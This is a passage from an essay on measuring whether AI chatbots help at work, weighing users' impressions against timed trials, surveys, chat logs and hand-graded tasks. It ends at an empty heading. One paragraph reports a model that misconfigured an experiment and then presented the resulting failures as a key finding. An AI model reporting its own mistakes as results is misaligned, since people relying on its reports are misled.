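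Marta may therefore be able to correct her belief, but she can follow an instrument without doing so. She can go on feeling that the chatbot is fast and still cancel it if her records show no saving, just as a clinician can disagree with a formula and still follow it. This works best if she writes down the rule before she starts measuring, for example that she will cancel if the chatbot doesn't save at least 15 minutes per summary on average. Otherwise her impression can influence the decision. If she likes the chatbot and the first ten timings are disappointing, she may decide that those documents were unusual and time ten more, though she would probably have stopped at ten if the timings had been good.

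The argument then works without its least plausible premises. Suppose a user's impression depends on a guess about what would have happened without the tool, and the user has an instrument that measures the same thing and has proved accurate on similar tasks. The impression may still contain some information, but people who combine the two by feel will probably give it too much weight. They should answer that question from the instrument's reading, using a rule fixed in advance, and overrule it only because of a specific fact that someone else could check. Once Marta has timed enough summaries with and without the tool, she can follow this policy to judge how many minutes it saves her, but not whether it has made the work less tedious, which her timer doesn't measure.

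## What is lost when first-person evidence is thrown out

Suppose Marta times 20 summaries, ten with the chatbot and ten without, and finds that it saves her four minutes on average. Her rule requires 15, so she cancels. She goes back to starting every summary from an empty page, and within a week she dreads long documents again. She measured the time correctly, but saving time was only one of her reasons for using the chatbot.

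### Benefits that exist only as experiences

A tool affects its user's effort, strain, boredom and enjoyment, and other people learn about these effects mainly by asking. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with short tasks, people found the work easier with an AI assistant but finished no sooner. Anyone who looked only at completion times would have concluded that the assistant made almost no difference. Yet someone who does such tasks all day might pay for an assistant that makes them easier.

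Medicine has the same problem with pain, nausea and fatigue, so researchers collect patient-reported outcomes, which are patients' own accounts of their condition, recorded without a doctor's interpretation. A 2011 trial by Wechsler and colleagues showed why these accounts need to be combined with physical measurements. On different visits, 39 people with asthma received a real inhaler, a fake inhaler, fake acupuncture or no treatment. The amount of air they could blow out in one second rose by about 20% with the real inhaler and about 7% in each of the other conditions. But they reported nearly as much improvement with the fake inhaler (45%) and the fake acupuncture (46%) as with the real inhaler (50%), and much less with no treatment (21%).

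A doctor who only asked patients how they felt would have thought the fake inhaler worked almost as well as the medicine, which is dangerous when someone's airways are still narrow. But with breathing measurements alone, the doctor would not have known that patients felt much better after a fake treatment than after none. The doctor needs both measures because neither reliably predicted the other.

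The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, accepts patients' reports as evidence under conditions set out in its 2009 guidance. Researchers have to show that a questionnaire covers what matters to patients, that people whose condition is stable give consistent answers, and that the scores change when the condition does. The FDA warns against questions that require patients to remember a long period, average over it or compare their present state with an earlier one. It also rarely considers a trial good enough to support claims based on patients' reports if the patients know what treatment they are getting.

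Marta could give a good answer to "How draining was that summary, from 1 to 7?" as soon as she finishes it. Answering "Has the chatbot made your job more pleasant?" would require her to do all three things the FDA warns against. Even with the better question, she can't meet the last condition, because she always knows whether she is using the chatbot, and her ratings will partly reflect what she expects from it. She would also need to know how large a change matters to her. Effort fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in Yu and colleagues' experiment, and she might find a drop of that size a welcome relief or barely notice it.

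Researchers can also look for signs of strain in the body. Liu and colleagues, for example, used skin sensors to guess when people were struggling with a question. But the skin's electrical activity also rises when people are excited or pleasantly surprised, so researchers have to compare the signal with something else to learn which pattern means strain. Because strain is a feeling, they eventually have to ask people how they feel.

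### METR's second trial

People's own reports can help answer questions about speed as well as effort. METR's follow-up to its trial with programmers shows how hard it can be to interpret a measurement of speed without asking the people involved.

METR began the follow-up in August 2025 and again decided at random whether programmers could use AI on each task. Ten of the original 16 programmers and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks. For the returning programmers, AI reduced the time a task took by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new ones, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR describes the first result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's data rule out that AI had no effect.

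METR called these data unreliable, mostly because some programmers and tasks were missing from them. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

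A simplified formula shows how much this could matter. Let w be the withheld tasks' share of all the hours a programmer's work would take without AI. If AI saves a share s₁ of the time on submitted tasks and s₂ on withheld ones, then

true saving = (1 − w) × s₁ + w × s₂

The trial can only estimate s₁, the saving on the tasks included in it. Suppose that s₁ is 4% and that the withheld tasks make up a quarter of the work. If AI would save 60% of the time on the withheld tasks, the true overall saving is 18%. If it would save 4% on them too, the overall saving is also 4%. If it would make them take 20% longer, AI slows the programmer down by 2% overall.

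The recorded times contain no information about w or s₂. METR learned from programmers that tasks were missing. These reports are fairly trustworthy, since people generally know what they have decided to do and what they would rather avoid. The programmers withheld the tasks because they expected AI to save a lot of time on them, and that expectation is less trustworthy, since the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. If the programmers were wrong again, the estimates may be closer to the truth than METR thinks. But the first trial gives METR's view some support, because AI slowed programmers down less on tasks where they had forecast larger savings.

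METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers another reason not to take part. It concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. People may well underreport how much money affects their choices, so the relative importance of the two causes is less certain than the fact that programmers declined.

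Some of the trouble would have shown up without asking anyone. Records can show how many programmers declined an invitation, and that one participant never completed a task assigned to be done without AI. A programmer who turns down $50 an hour evidently values AI, but a count of refusals can't show whether that's because they expect it to save time or because they enjoy work more with it. One of the original programmers, asked to join the follow-up, was torn between helping and the fact that "I really like using AI!" Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

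Programmers also told METR that they sometimes produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, and that they worked on other things while an AI agent ran. In the first trial, self-reported times had agreed well with screen recordings, but this time some participants warned that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR agrees that it needs a better trial. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people and tasks drop out. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, which would prevent people from withholding any, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. That would reduce the selection of tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would be harder to recruit, and detecting the same effect would take more participants.

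These would be better instruments in some respects, and the programmers' complaints helped METR see what to improve. Someone who would judge only by instruments can say that the complaints raised the question and a new trial should settle it, which is a good answer for a research organisation with time to run one. In the meantime, METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of conversations with them.

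### What people use AI for

Chat logs seem like a good way to find out what people use AI for at work, because they don't rely on memory. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared such logs with a nationally representative survey of American workers. The survey asked people for their occupation, then showed them the ten most important tasks listed for it in a government database. People chose the tasks they regularly did and said which of those they had used AI for.

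The researchers compared the results with published data from other teams, who had sorted chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot into tasks from the same database. The correlation between every pair of sources was below 0.4, so the logs differed from one another as well as from what the workers reported.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how software sorts the chats. Over 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which the database lists that task. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. The software usually has the text of the conversation but not the user's occupation, so it puts many kinds of work into a few general categories. The ten most common tasks accounted for 46% to 61% of AI use in the chat data, compared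 with 22% in the survey.

If Marta pastes in two pages and asks the chatbot to halve them, the software will probably count this as editing, while she knows that she is preparing advice on a landlord levy. The log is a more exact record of her request, but she is a better source on what the work was for.

The survey wasn't necessarily right wherever it disagreed with the logs. It counted workers who used AI for a task, while the logs counted chats, so someone who sends 50 requests a day counts once in the survey and 50 times in the logs. Even perfectly accurate data of these two kinds could correlate weakly. Workers may also forget small requests. Bick and colleagues found that the ranking of tasks stayed similar from one round of the survey to the next, which shows that people weren't answering at random, but a mistake they always make would be just as stable. The sources agree better on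 broad activities. Earlier rounds of the survey showed, as the ChatGPT data did, that people most often used AI to help with writing.

Adding each user's occupation to the logs, either from the user or from an employer's records, would solve part of the problem. That may be enough for a study of the whole economy. But the logs would still not show whether Marta wanted a shorter text for a minister or for herself, which matters if she is trying to decide what the chatbot is good for.

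### Graders who know the work

Human judgement can also reveal differences that an automatic score misses. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% on hand-graded tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

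In the later round of testing, the index rated two models equal although the graders found a difference. An earlier round had produced the opposite pattern. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index and Claude Fable 5.1 was below it (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but both models scored 65% on the hand-graded work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

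Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and these can leave out much of what makes work useful. In one of their tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed this work, but people who run such experiments could tell that the setup was at fault. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style but still made a chart too cluttered to communicate well.

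The October round used only 11 tasks, so the choice of tasks could affect the scores considerably. More importantly, the graders scored the results by hand against a list of qualities they would expect in an employee's work, not by how helpful the model felt to work with. Their success therefore gives Marta no reason to trust a vague feeling that one chatbot is better than another.

Someone who trusts only instruments could reasonably count these grades as instruments too, but then a good instrument may consist largely of human judgement. People with experience of the work had to decide what belonged on the list and whether each item had been met. AI models can't simply take over the grading, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.

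### When a count becomes a target

Another problem with benchmarks is that developers sometimes train a model for them, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high-school student to pass the SAT, an American college admission test. The model's score then rises more than its ability to do other work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

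Counts of output have the same weakness. Suppose Marta's manager wants to know whether the chatbot is worth its price and counts how many summaries her team writes. The team deals with ten consultation documents a month and writes one summary of each, so the count is a good measure of how many documents it gets through:

summaries = documents × summaries per document

The manager then announces that only teams with rising numbers will keep their chatbot. Marta's team starts writing separate summaries of each document for landlords, tenants and councils. The count rises from ten to 30, but the team still deals with ten documents. If nobody needed the extra versions, using the chatbot to produce them added nothing of value.

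A chatbot makes it easier to game the counts used to assess it. Without one, the team would have had to work much harder to produce 30 summaries, which would have discouraged them from gaming the count. AI can inflate counts of code just as easily.

If Marta hopes the chatbot will pass her 15-minute test, she may, without meaning to cheat, give it the shorter documents or stop the clock before she checks the figures. Her timer would still be accurate, but the minutes would no longer measure how much time the chatbot saves on a finished summary.

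The people doing the work are often the first to know that a count has lost its meaning. Marta's colleagues could tell the manager that they now write three summaries where they used to write one, but they have a reason to keep quiet. If the manager replaced the count with a survey about how helpful the chatbot is, they could game that even more easily by ticking a higher number. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason not to attach a reward to any single measure, including a rating, but it is not a reason to trust impressions over instruments.

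The manager could get a better measure by counting documents instead of summaries, or by asking someone outside the team to grade a few summaries without knowing who wrote them or how. These measures would be harder to game, though staff may eventually find a way if the reward is large enough. A manager who listens to staff about how they are meeting a target will probably learn of any gaming sooner than one who only reads the totals. Staff can point to the extra summaries, so the manager can check what they say.

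### How people came to trust thermometers

All these cases raise the question of how anyone knows an instrument is accurate. Comparing it with a better instrument only helps if there is already a reason to trust the better one, and at some point there was no better one.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traces how scientists dealt with this problem for heat. Before thermometers, people had thermoscopes, typically tubes in which a liquid moved up or down as the temperature changed. A thermoscope had no scale, so it could show that one thing was warmer than another but not by how much. With no thermometer to test it against, people at first trusted it because the liquid moved one way when things felt warmer and the other way when they felt colder. If a thermoscope had given the same reading in snow as beside a fire, they would have doubted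 the thermoscope rather than their senses.

Once people trusted thermoscopes, they could use them to correct their sense of touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading for that water and agrees with touch in most other cases, so it makes sense to believe the thermoscope here.

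Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from the best standard they have, even though they can't prove it is right. They use it to develop a better standard, then use that one to correct the first. He compares this to examining his own scratched glasses. Without them he sees too badly to make out the scratches, but if he puts them on and looks in a mirror, he can see them.

Makers could mark the freezing point of water as 0 and the boiling point as 100 and divide the distance between them evenly, but thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at both ends and not in the middle. The table shows their readings in the same surroundings.

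| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Touch was far too crude to decide between 50 and 44. To find out which liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises, scientists would have needed to know the temperature already. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't depend on knowing it. He built several thermometers of the same type with small differences and checked whether they agreed. A type of thermometer that gave different readings in the same situation could not be right every time. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made with different kinds of glass, whereas air thermometers agreed much better.

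Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that, on Chang's account, the agreement Regnault found was not final proof. Regnault could always have varied something else, and he needed trained judgement to decide when the agreement was good enough.

Marta can trust her timer to measure minutes, but she is also using it to measure how much the chatbot helps, and that use needs its own justification. Part of that justification is that people usually find it helpful to finish sooner. If a tool shortened every task but left its users exhausted and unhappy with their work, most people would question time as a measure of help before they called the tool helpful. Epoch AI's list of qualities similarly started from what its staff regarded as good work. Instrument-only judgement depends on the claim that instruments are more accurate, so it rests partly on the kind of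 evidence that the policy would exclude.

People who trust measurements over impressions have a strong reply. Touch helped to establish that thermometers were reliable, but nobody today would overrule a thermometer because the bath feels warmer than it reads. If measures of helpfulness develop the same way, people might need their impressions to choose good measures, but not after they have found them.

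Most measures of AI's helpfulness aren't at that stage yet. The three sets of chat logs would do badly on a test like Regnault's, since they barely agree on which tasks people use AI for. The test isn't quite fair, though, because Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot have different users, who may use AI for different things. Surveys can be inconsistent too. METR got different answers to two supposedly equivalent questions about value.

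Some aspects of helpfulness may never have a standard meaning. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a conference paper on how researchers develop questionnaires, compares Chang's account of temperature with measures of quality of life. It argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised but the meaning of quality of life can't. Helpfulness seems to have aspects of both kinds. Time saved can be measured in the same minutes for everyone, but whether a tool has made a job better depends on what a person wants from the job.

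Feelings may still be measurable. Barwich and Chang argue in *Sensory Measurements* that measurements made with the senses are real measurements. They face the same problems as physical measurements, such as connecting a procedure to what it is meant to measure and making results uniform, and researchers can address these through the same gradual correction. Ratings of strain could improve this way, as patients' reports have in medicine, though they would still begin with someone saying how the work felt.

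### Feelings that only raise questions

People who would rely only on measurements can offer a compromise in which feelings may raise questions but never settle them. If Marta feels uneasy about a summary, she asks a colleague to check it against the source, and the result of that check decides the matter. She loses little by working this way when the question is about errors or time.

Using a feeling to decide what gets checked already gives it some weight as evidence, since there would be no reason to follow it if it carried no information. Suppose four of Marta's 20 summaries contain a serious mistake, and her colleague has time to check five. If they pick five at random, they should expect to find one of the four. If Marta picks the five that worry her most and two of them contain serious mistakes, the check finds twice as many as they would expect from a random pick. She should still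 include some summaries that don't worry her, because some mistakes may give her no sense that anything is wrong.

The compromise also assumes that Marta can wait for an answer. Between Epoch AI's tests in October and November 2026, newer versions replaced both models that had led the first round. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure. If Marta's chatbot changes every few weeks, some of her 20 timings will come from a version she no longer uses. She can take new ones, but she has to decide whether to use the chatbot in the meantime.

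Even current and accurate timings don't measure how much a less draining afternoon is worth to her. Her rule counted only the minutes the chatbot saved and required 15 per summary, so it left out the benefit of not starting from an empty page. Suppose she would willingly spend 12 extra minutes on a summary to avoid starting from one. With the four minutes it saved, the chatbot was worth 16 minutes per summary to her, so by her own standards she was wrong to cancel it.

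## Combining impressions with measurements and testing a tool yourself

Marta can combine her impression that the chatbot saves her time with her record of 20 timed summaries, because both are evidence about how much time it saves, if any. She starts with the estimate her other evidence supports and moves it part of the way towards her impression. How far she should move it depends on how biased and how erratic her impressions are.

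### A formula for weighing an impression

The formula uses ratios of times instead of minutes, because a tool that saves ten minutes on a short job will probably save more on a long one. If T₁ is the time a job takes with the tool and T₀ the time without it, the true effect is

t = ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

An effect of 0 means that the tool makes no difference, −0.69 that it halves the time, and +0.69 that it doubles it. Marta's impression r, on the same scale, is the true effect plus her bias b plus noise:

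r = t + b + noise

The noise covers everything that makes her impressions vary for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a bad night's sleep. She also has an estimate m that doesn't depend on her impression, which statisticians call the prior mean. It might come from other people's trials or from her own timings. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and have nothing to do with each other, her best estimate is

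m + w(r − b − m), where w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

A variance is the square of a standard deviation, which measures how far off a value typically is. Marta subtracts her bias from her impression, then starts at m and moves a fraction w of the way towards the corrected impression.

Suppose she feels that the chatbot cuts her time by 20%, so r = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. She assumes a bias of −0.40, has no other reason to expect a saving or a loss (m = 0), and puts both standard deviations at 0.3. The weight is then 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5, and her estimate is

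0 + 0.5 × (−0.22 + 0.40 − 0) = +0.09

Since e^0.09 ≈ 1.09, she should guess that the chatbot makes her about 9% slower. This conclusion is weak because the estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.21, which leaves about one chance in three that the chatbot saves her time.

Marta can't know her bias exactly, and her uncertainty about it counts as additional noise in the formula. If b could easily be off by 0.85, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.3 to √(0.3² + 0.85²) ≈ 0.9. The weight on her impression falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.1, so it hardly matters any more, and the estimate falls to +0.02.

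Judging by instruments alone means setting w = 0 and keeping m. That is nearly right when impressions are very noisy or m is already precise. But someone who ignores impressions and has measured nothing still needs a source for m. If Marta takes hers from enthusiastic colleagues, she replaces her own impression with theirs, along with any bias they have. If m already reflects months of feeling that the chatbot is fast, the formula counts that feeling twice.

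### Borrowing someone else's bias

The bias of −0.40 comes from METR's first trial, by Becker and colleagues. The programmers believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been without AI, but the measured figure was 119%, and ln 0.80 − ln 1.19 ≈ −0.40. This bias may not be the right correction for everyone who feels faster with AI.

The Copilot trial shows why that would be a mistake. Its programmers finished 56% faster but estimated a gain of only 35%. If both figures are reductions in time, their bias was ln 0.65 − ln 0.44 ≈ +0.39, almost exactly the opposite of the earlier bias. The table applies different biases to Marta's impression that she saved 20%, with the other values unchanged.

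| Assumed bias | b | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as METR's programmers | −0.40 | 9% more time |
| None | 0 | 10% less time |
| Same as the Copilot programmers | +0.39 | 26% less time |

The choice of b determines whether the same feeling counts for or against the chatbot. If Marta can't tell which group she resembles, she could assume that b is around 0, give or take 0.4. The noise is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, the weight is about 0.26, and she estimates a saving of 6%.

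For programmers, b is probably negative more often than positive, since *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found more positive effects in perceptions than in objective measures across its 45 papers and reports. But the paper gives no figure to subtract, and Marta isn't a programmer. Judgements of helpfulness can also err in the other direction. In the study by Kewenig and colleagues, people who used planning panels wrote slightly better briefs but rated the AI less helpful. To learn her own bias, Marta has to compare her impressions with measurements of her own work.

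### Trials with one patient

Doctors have a similar problem when a drug helps some patients but not others, because the average result of a large trial doesn't show whether the drug will help a particular patient. One solution is an n-of-1 trial, in which a single patient alternates several times between a treatment and something to compare it with. According to *N-of-1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), Hogben and Sim presented the idea to physicians in 1953, but it only caught on thirty years later, with the help of a persuasive advocate, Gordon Guyatt. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published n-of-1 trials.

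*Application of n-of-1 treatment trials in schizophrenia*, a systematic review, describes the method as very similar to ordinary trial and error, but with precautions against bias. Doctors balance the order of the treatments, hide from the patient which one they are getting when possible, and measure the results systematically.

*A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (Samuel, Wootton and colleagues, 2022) recommends such trials for stable, chronic conditions whose treatments start and stop working quickly and have effects that doctors can measure objectively. Marta's summaries fit this fairly well. She writes them regularly, any help from the chatbot starts as soon as she opens it, and she can time the work. The method would be a poor fit for a one-off project, because she would have nothing to compare it with.

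She also has two disadvantages compared with a patient. Nobody can give her a placebo chatbot, so she will always know when she is using the real one. And every document is different, so her times will vary more than they would if she could repeat the same task.

Mike Judge, a software developer whom FlowingData's *Lack of promised coding productivity with AI tools* (2025) describes as sceptical of the promised gains, tested how AI affected his own speed. In an account quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*, he says he estimated how long each task would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished. After six weeks, he still couldn't tell whether AI was making him faster or slower.

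### A trial of your own

Before Marta starts a trial, she should write down what she will measure and which result would change her decision. Her main outcome could be the minutes from opening a document to having a summary ready to send. She can also rate how draining each summary was as soon as she finishes it. If she collects six unrelated measures and then reports whichever looks best, she has about a 26% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the chatbot changes nothing.

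Next, she lists the summaries she has to write anyway. If she adds tasks after she knows which ones she can use the chatbot for, she may invent jobs that suit it, like her slide decks. Leaving tasks off the list can mislead her just as much, as in METR's second trial. Even in the first trial, the participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* held back tasks that felt "sufficiently important or daunting". Marta can leave out such tasks too, but she should record each one with its estimated length, and not assume that her result applies to them.

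Marta's list may not represent her usual work even if she withholds nothing. Becker and colleagues asked programmers to split up any task that would take more than two hours, and one programmer described the result as his normal tasks "sampled from the small end". If Marta tests the chatbot only on short documents, she will learn little about how it handles long ones.

She should then estimate how long each summary would take her by hand, so that she can adjust for some documents being harder than others. In METR's trial, such estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If Marta's estimates correlate equally well with her times on the logarithmic scale, adjusting for them removes about 36% of the variance in her times, and she needs about a third fewer tasks. She has to estimate before the coin toss, because knowing that she can use the chatbot could change her estimates.

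Estimates for individual tasks will often be far off. A METR participant who writes at domenic.me estimated 30 minutes for a performance problem that took 4 hours and 7 minutes with AI allowed, and 20 minutes for a bug that he fixed by hand in six minutes. He wondered whether the researchers had been unlucky, but decided it made more sense to trust the pooled results than to second-guess single tasks. For the same reason, Marta should not explain away the timings she dislikes.

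It is best for Marta to pair summaries with similar estimates and toss the coin to decide which of the two she writes with the chatbot. Tossing separately for every task can produce uneven groups, as it did in METR's trial, where AI was allowed on 136 tasks and not on 110. De Carvalho and colleagues also warn that trends over time can look like an effect of the treatment. If Marta is getting faster at summaries in general, or the company updates the chatbot halfway through, writing the two summaries in each pair close together will reduce the distortion.

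Pairing can't remove carryover, where a treatment keeps working after the patient stops taking it. Doctors often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, to let the first one wear off. But if Marta learns a good outline from the chatbot and uses it for the summaries she writes by hand, a gap won't make her forget the outline. Her unaided times will improve, and the chatbot will seem less useful than it is. If months of using the chatbot have made her slower at writing by hand, it will seem more useful than it would have when she was in practice.

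The coin flips give Marta a fair comparison only if she follows them. Becker and colleagues found AI in use on three of 54 recorded tasks where it wasn't allowed, at least once apparently by accident. They also let programmers choose the order of their tasks, so they couldn't rule out that people did the no-AI tasks when they had more energy. Marta can avoid that problem by working through her list in order. She also has to finish every summary she starts, because if she gives up on the ones that go badly by hand, only the quick ones will remain and the chatbot will seem slow by comparison.

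The measured time has to include all the work the summary requires, including writing prompts, checking figures and making corrections a colleague asks for later. Programmers in METR's study spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and nine when it wasn't. That difference could be due to chance, but timing only the first draft would have missed it.

Timing gets harder when several AI agents run at once. Suppose Marta starts three summaries at nine o'clock, with an agent working on each, and finishes them all at half past ten. If she times each one from start to finish, she will record 90 minutes three times, although all three together took 90 minutes. If she counts only the minutes she spent typing, she will leave out the reading and the effort of switching between documents. The participant at domenic.me says he would now run all his AI tasks in parallel,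 which METR's first trial wasn't set up to measure.

Marta could deal with this by tossing a coin for each day instead of each summary. At the end of each day, she would add up her advance estimates for the summaries she had finished, so that a long document counts for more than a short one. Each day would give her only one observation, however many summaries she wrote. She would also have to make sure that no agent she started on a chatbot day was still running the next day.

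To find out whether faster summaries are also worse, Marta needs a colleague to grade them without knowing which ones the chatbot helped with. The chatbot's style may reveal this, so she can ask the colleague to guess. If most of the guesses are right, the grades may reflect the colleague's opinion of AI. A few days later, she can test her own understanding by explaining each document to someone without using the summary or the chatbot. If she rereads the summary first, or skips documents she expects to fail on, the results will overstate how much she understood.

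Marta will probably have to depart from the plan, for example because a document gets withdrawn. *N-of-1 trials*, an article on how to make the method more useful, recommends explaining any change to the number or order of treatment periods. She can explain each of her own changes in a line or two, so that she can check later whether most of them favoured one side.

### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks Marta needs depends on how large an effect she wants to detect and how much her times vary anyway. For each arm of the trial (with the chatbot and without), she needs about

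n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the effect and σ is the standard deviation of times among tasks done the same way, both in log time. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the tool makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it will detect a real effect of size δ four times out of five.

A standard deviation of 0.4 means that if a typical summary takes an hour, about two thirds of them take between 40 and 90 minutes. To detect a 20% cut in time, for which δ = ln 0.8 ≈ −0.223, Marta would need

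2 × 2.8² × 0.4² ÷ 0.223² ≈ 50 summaries in each arm

| Reduction in time | Tasks per arm if σ = 0.4 | Tasks per arm if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 510 |
| 20% | 50 | 115 |
| 30% | 20 | 45 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 |

The smallest trials need a task or two more than this, because Marta would have to estimate σ from the same few tasks. The column for 0.6 may be more realistic for programming, because METR's confidence interval of 2% to 39% implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, even after the researchers adjusted for the programmers' forecasts.

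Marta's own measurements are also weak, except for detecting large effects. At two summaries a week, she would need almost a year to detect a 20% saving, and she might be using a different model by then. She could detect a 50% saving in about six weeks.

If the ten summaries she wrote by hand typically took 60 minutes and the ten she wrote with the chatbot took 56, a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about 20 minutes to a loss of about 20 minutes. She cancelled because the chatbot hadn't saved her 15 minutes per summary, but she couldn't tell from her timings whether it had. She could still follow the rule, as long as she understood that she was cancelling for lack of proof.

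Judge's trial had the same limitation. An excerpt in jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) gives his median result as 21% slower with AI, but he thought he would need another four months of data to show a difference in either direction. Added to his first six weeks, that would have given him nearly four times as much data and about half the uncertainty. If that would have been just enough to show a difference, the 21% slowdown was only about one standard error from zero when he stopped. He also said he could definitely rule out a large gain, such as a doubling of his speed, which is consistent because a doubling would be more than four standard errors from his result.

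The result of a personal trial applies only to the person who runs it and the kind of work it includes. Kling accepts that AI may not have helped Judge, but guesses that Judge is among the best 2% of software developers. Kling is a beginner, and with Claude's help he finished a web project in a couple of weeks that he thinks would otherwise have taken him years. He may well be right that AI helped him, because such a large effect hardly needs a trial, although he would probably never have attempted the project without AI.

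### Putting the result back into the formula

Marta can now use her timings as the prior mean. A reduction from 60 minutes to 56 gives m = −0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for a trial with ten summaries in each arm. If she still feels that the chatbot saves her 20% of her time but doesn't know her bias, b is around 0, the noise is 0.5, and her impression gets a weight of 0.11. The combined estimate is a saving of about 8%, compared with 7% from the timings alone.

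Before Marta timed anything, the same impression had a weight of 0.26. After 50 summaries in each arm, its weight would be about 0.02, and ignoring it would make practically no difference. Her impressions of speed lose influence as she collects better data, so she doesn't have to decide once and for all whether to trust them.

The trial can also give her an estimate of her own bias, b, if she writes down how much time she thinks the chatbot saved before she adds up the timings. She can't use this estimate to correct her impression of the same chatbot, because subtracting it would just reproduce the timings. But when she next tries a new tool and feels faster, it will be a better correction than METR's −0.40. It will still be rough, because any error in the measured effect becomes an error in b, and her impressions of another tool may be biased differently.

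### Cheaper checks

Most people won't test a chatbot by tossing a coin before each of 100 tasks to decide whether to use it. Several smaller checks can find large errors, and they don't require anyone to work without the chatbot.

#### Logging predictions

Before each job with the chatbot, Marta can write down how long she expects it to take, then compare that with the clock. Here is an invented week:

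| Job | Predicted with chatbot | Actual with chatbot | ln(predicted ÷ actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing note | 30 min | 45 min | −0.41 |
| Short summary | 40 min | 50 min | −0.22 |
| Letter | 25 min | 40 min | −0.47 |
| Long summary | 60 min | 75 min | −0.22 |
| Speech | 45 min | 60 min | −0.29 |

The average of the last column is −0.32, so her predictions come to about 72% of the actual times. Her errors are fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so she can improve her next prediction by multiplying it by about 1.4. This correction is provisional because it is based on only five jobs.

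Marta can use the log to catch the main error behind the speedup illusion, which is underestimating how long tasks take with AI. The log doesn't measure how much time the chatbot saves, because it contains no jobs done by hand. To test her judgements about accuracy, she can write down how sure she is of each figure and calculate a Brier score once a colleague has checked the figures. It is uncertain whether such feedback would improve her judgement, because the evidence on feedback is limited, but she can use the log to correct her estimates even if her feelings don't change.

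#### Spot-checking

Marta can pick some of the chatbot's statements at random and check them against the source. If she checks 30 and finds no errors, she may conclude that it is practically always right. But if 10% of its statements were wrong, she would still have a 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4% chance of finding none. If 5% were wrong, the chance would be 21%. The highest error rate that 30 clean checks leave reasonably possible, at the usual 95% level, is

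1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of checks, which gives 10% here. To show that the error rate is below 1%, she would need about 300 checks without an error. If she found three errors in 30 checks, her best estimate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 27%.

These figures assume that Marta would catch every error in the statements she checks. If she notices only 80% of them, 30 clean checks are still consistent with an error rate of about 12%. The figures also assume that the errors are independent. Thirty figures from one summary are much weaker evidence than one figure from each of 30 summaries, because the chatbot could have read that one document correctly and misread the others. Checking statements in a summary also doesn't show what the chatbot left out, so she needs a separate check for omissions.

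#### Explaining the result

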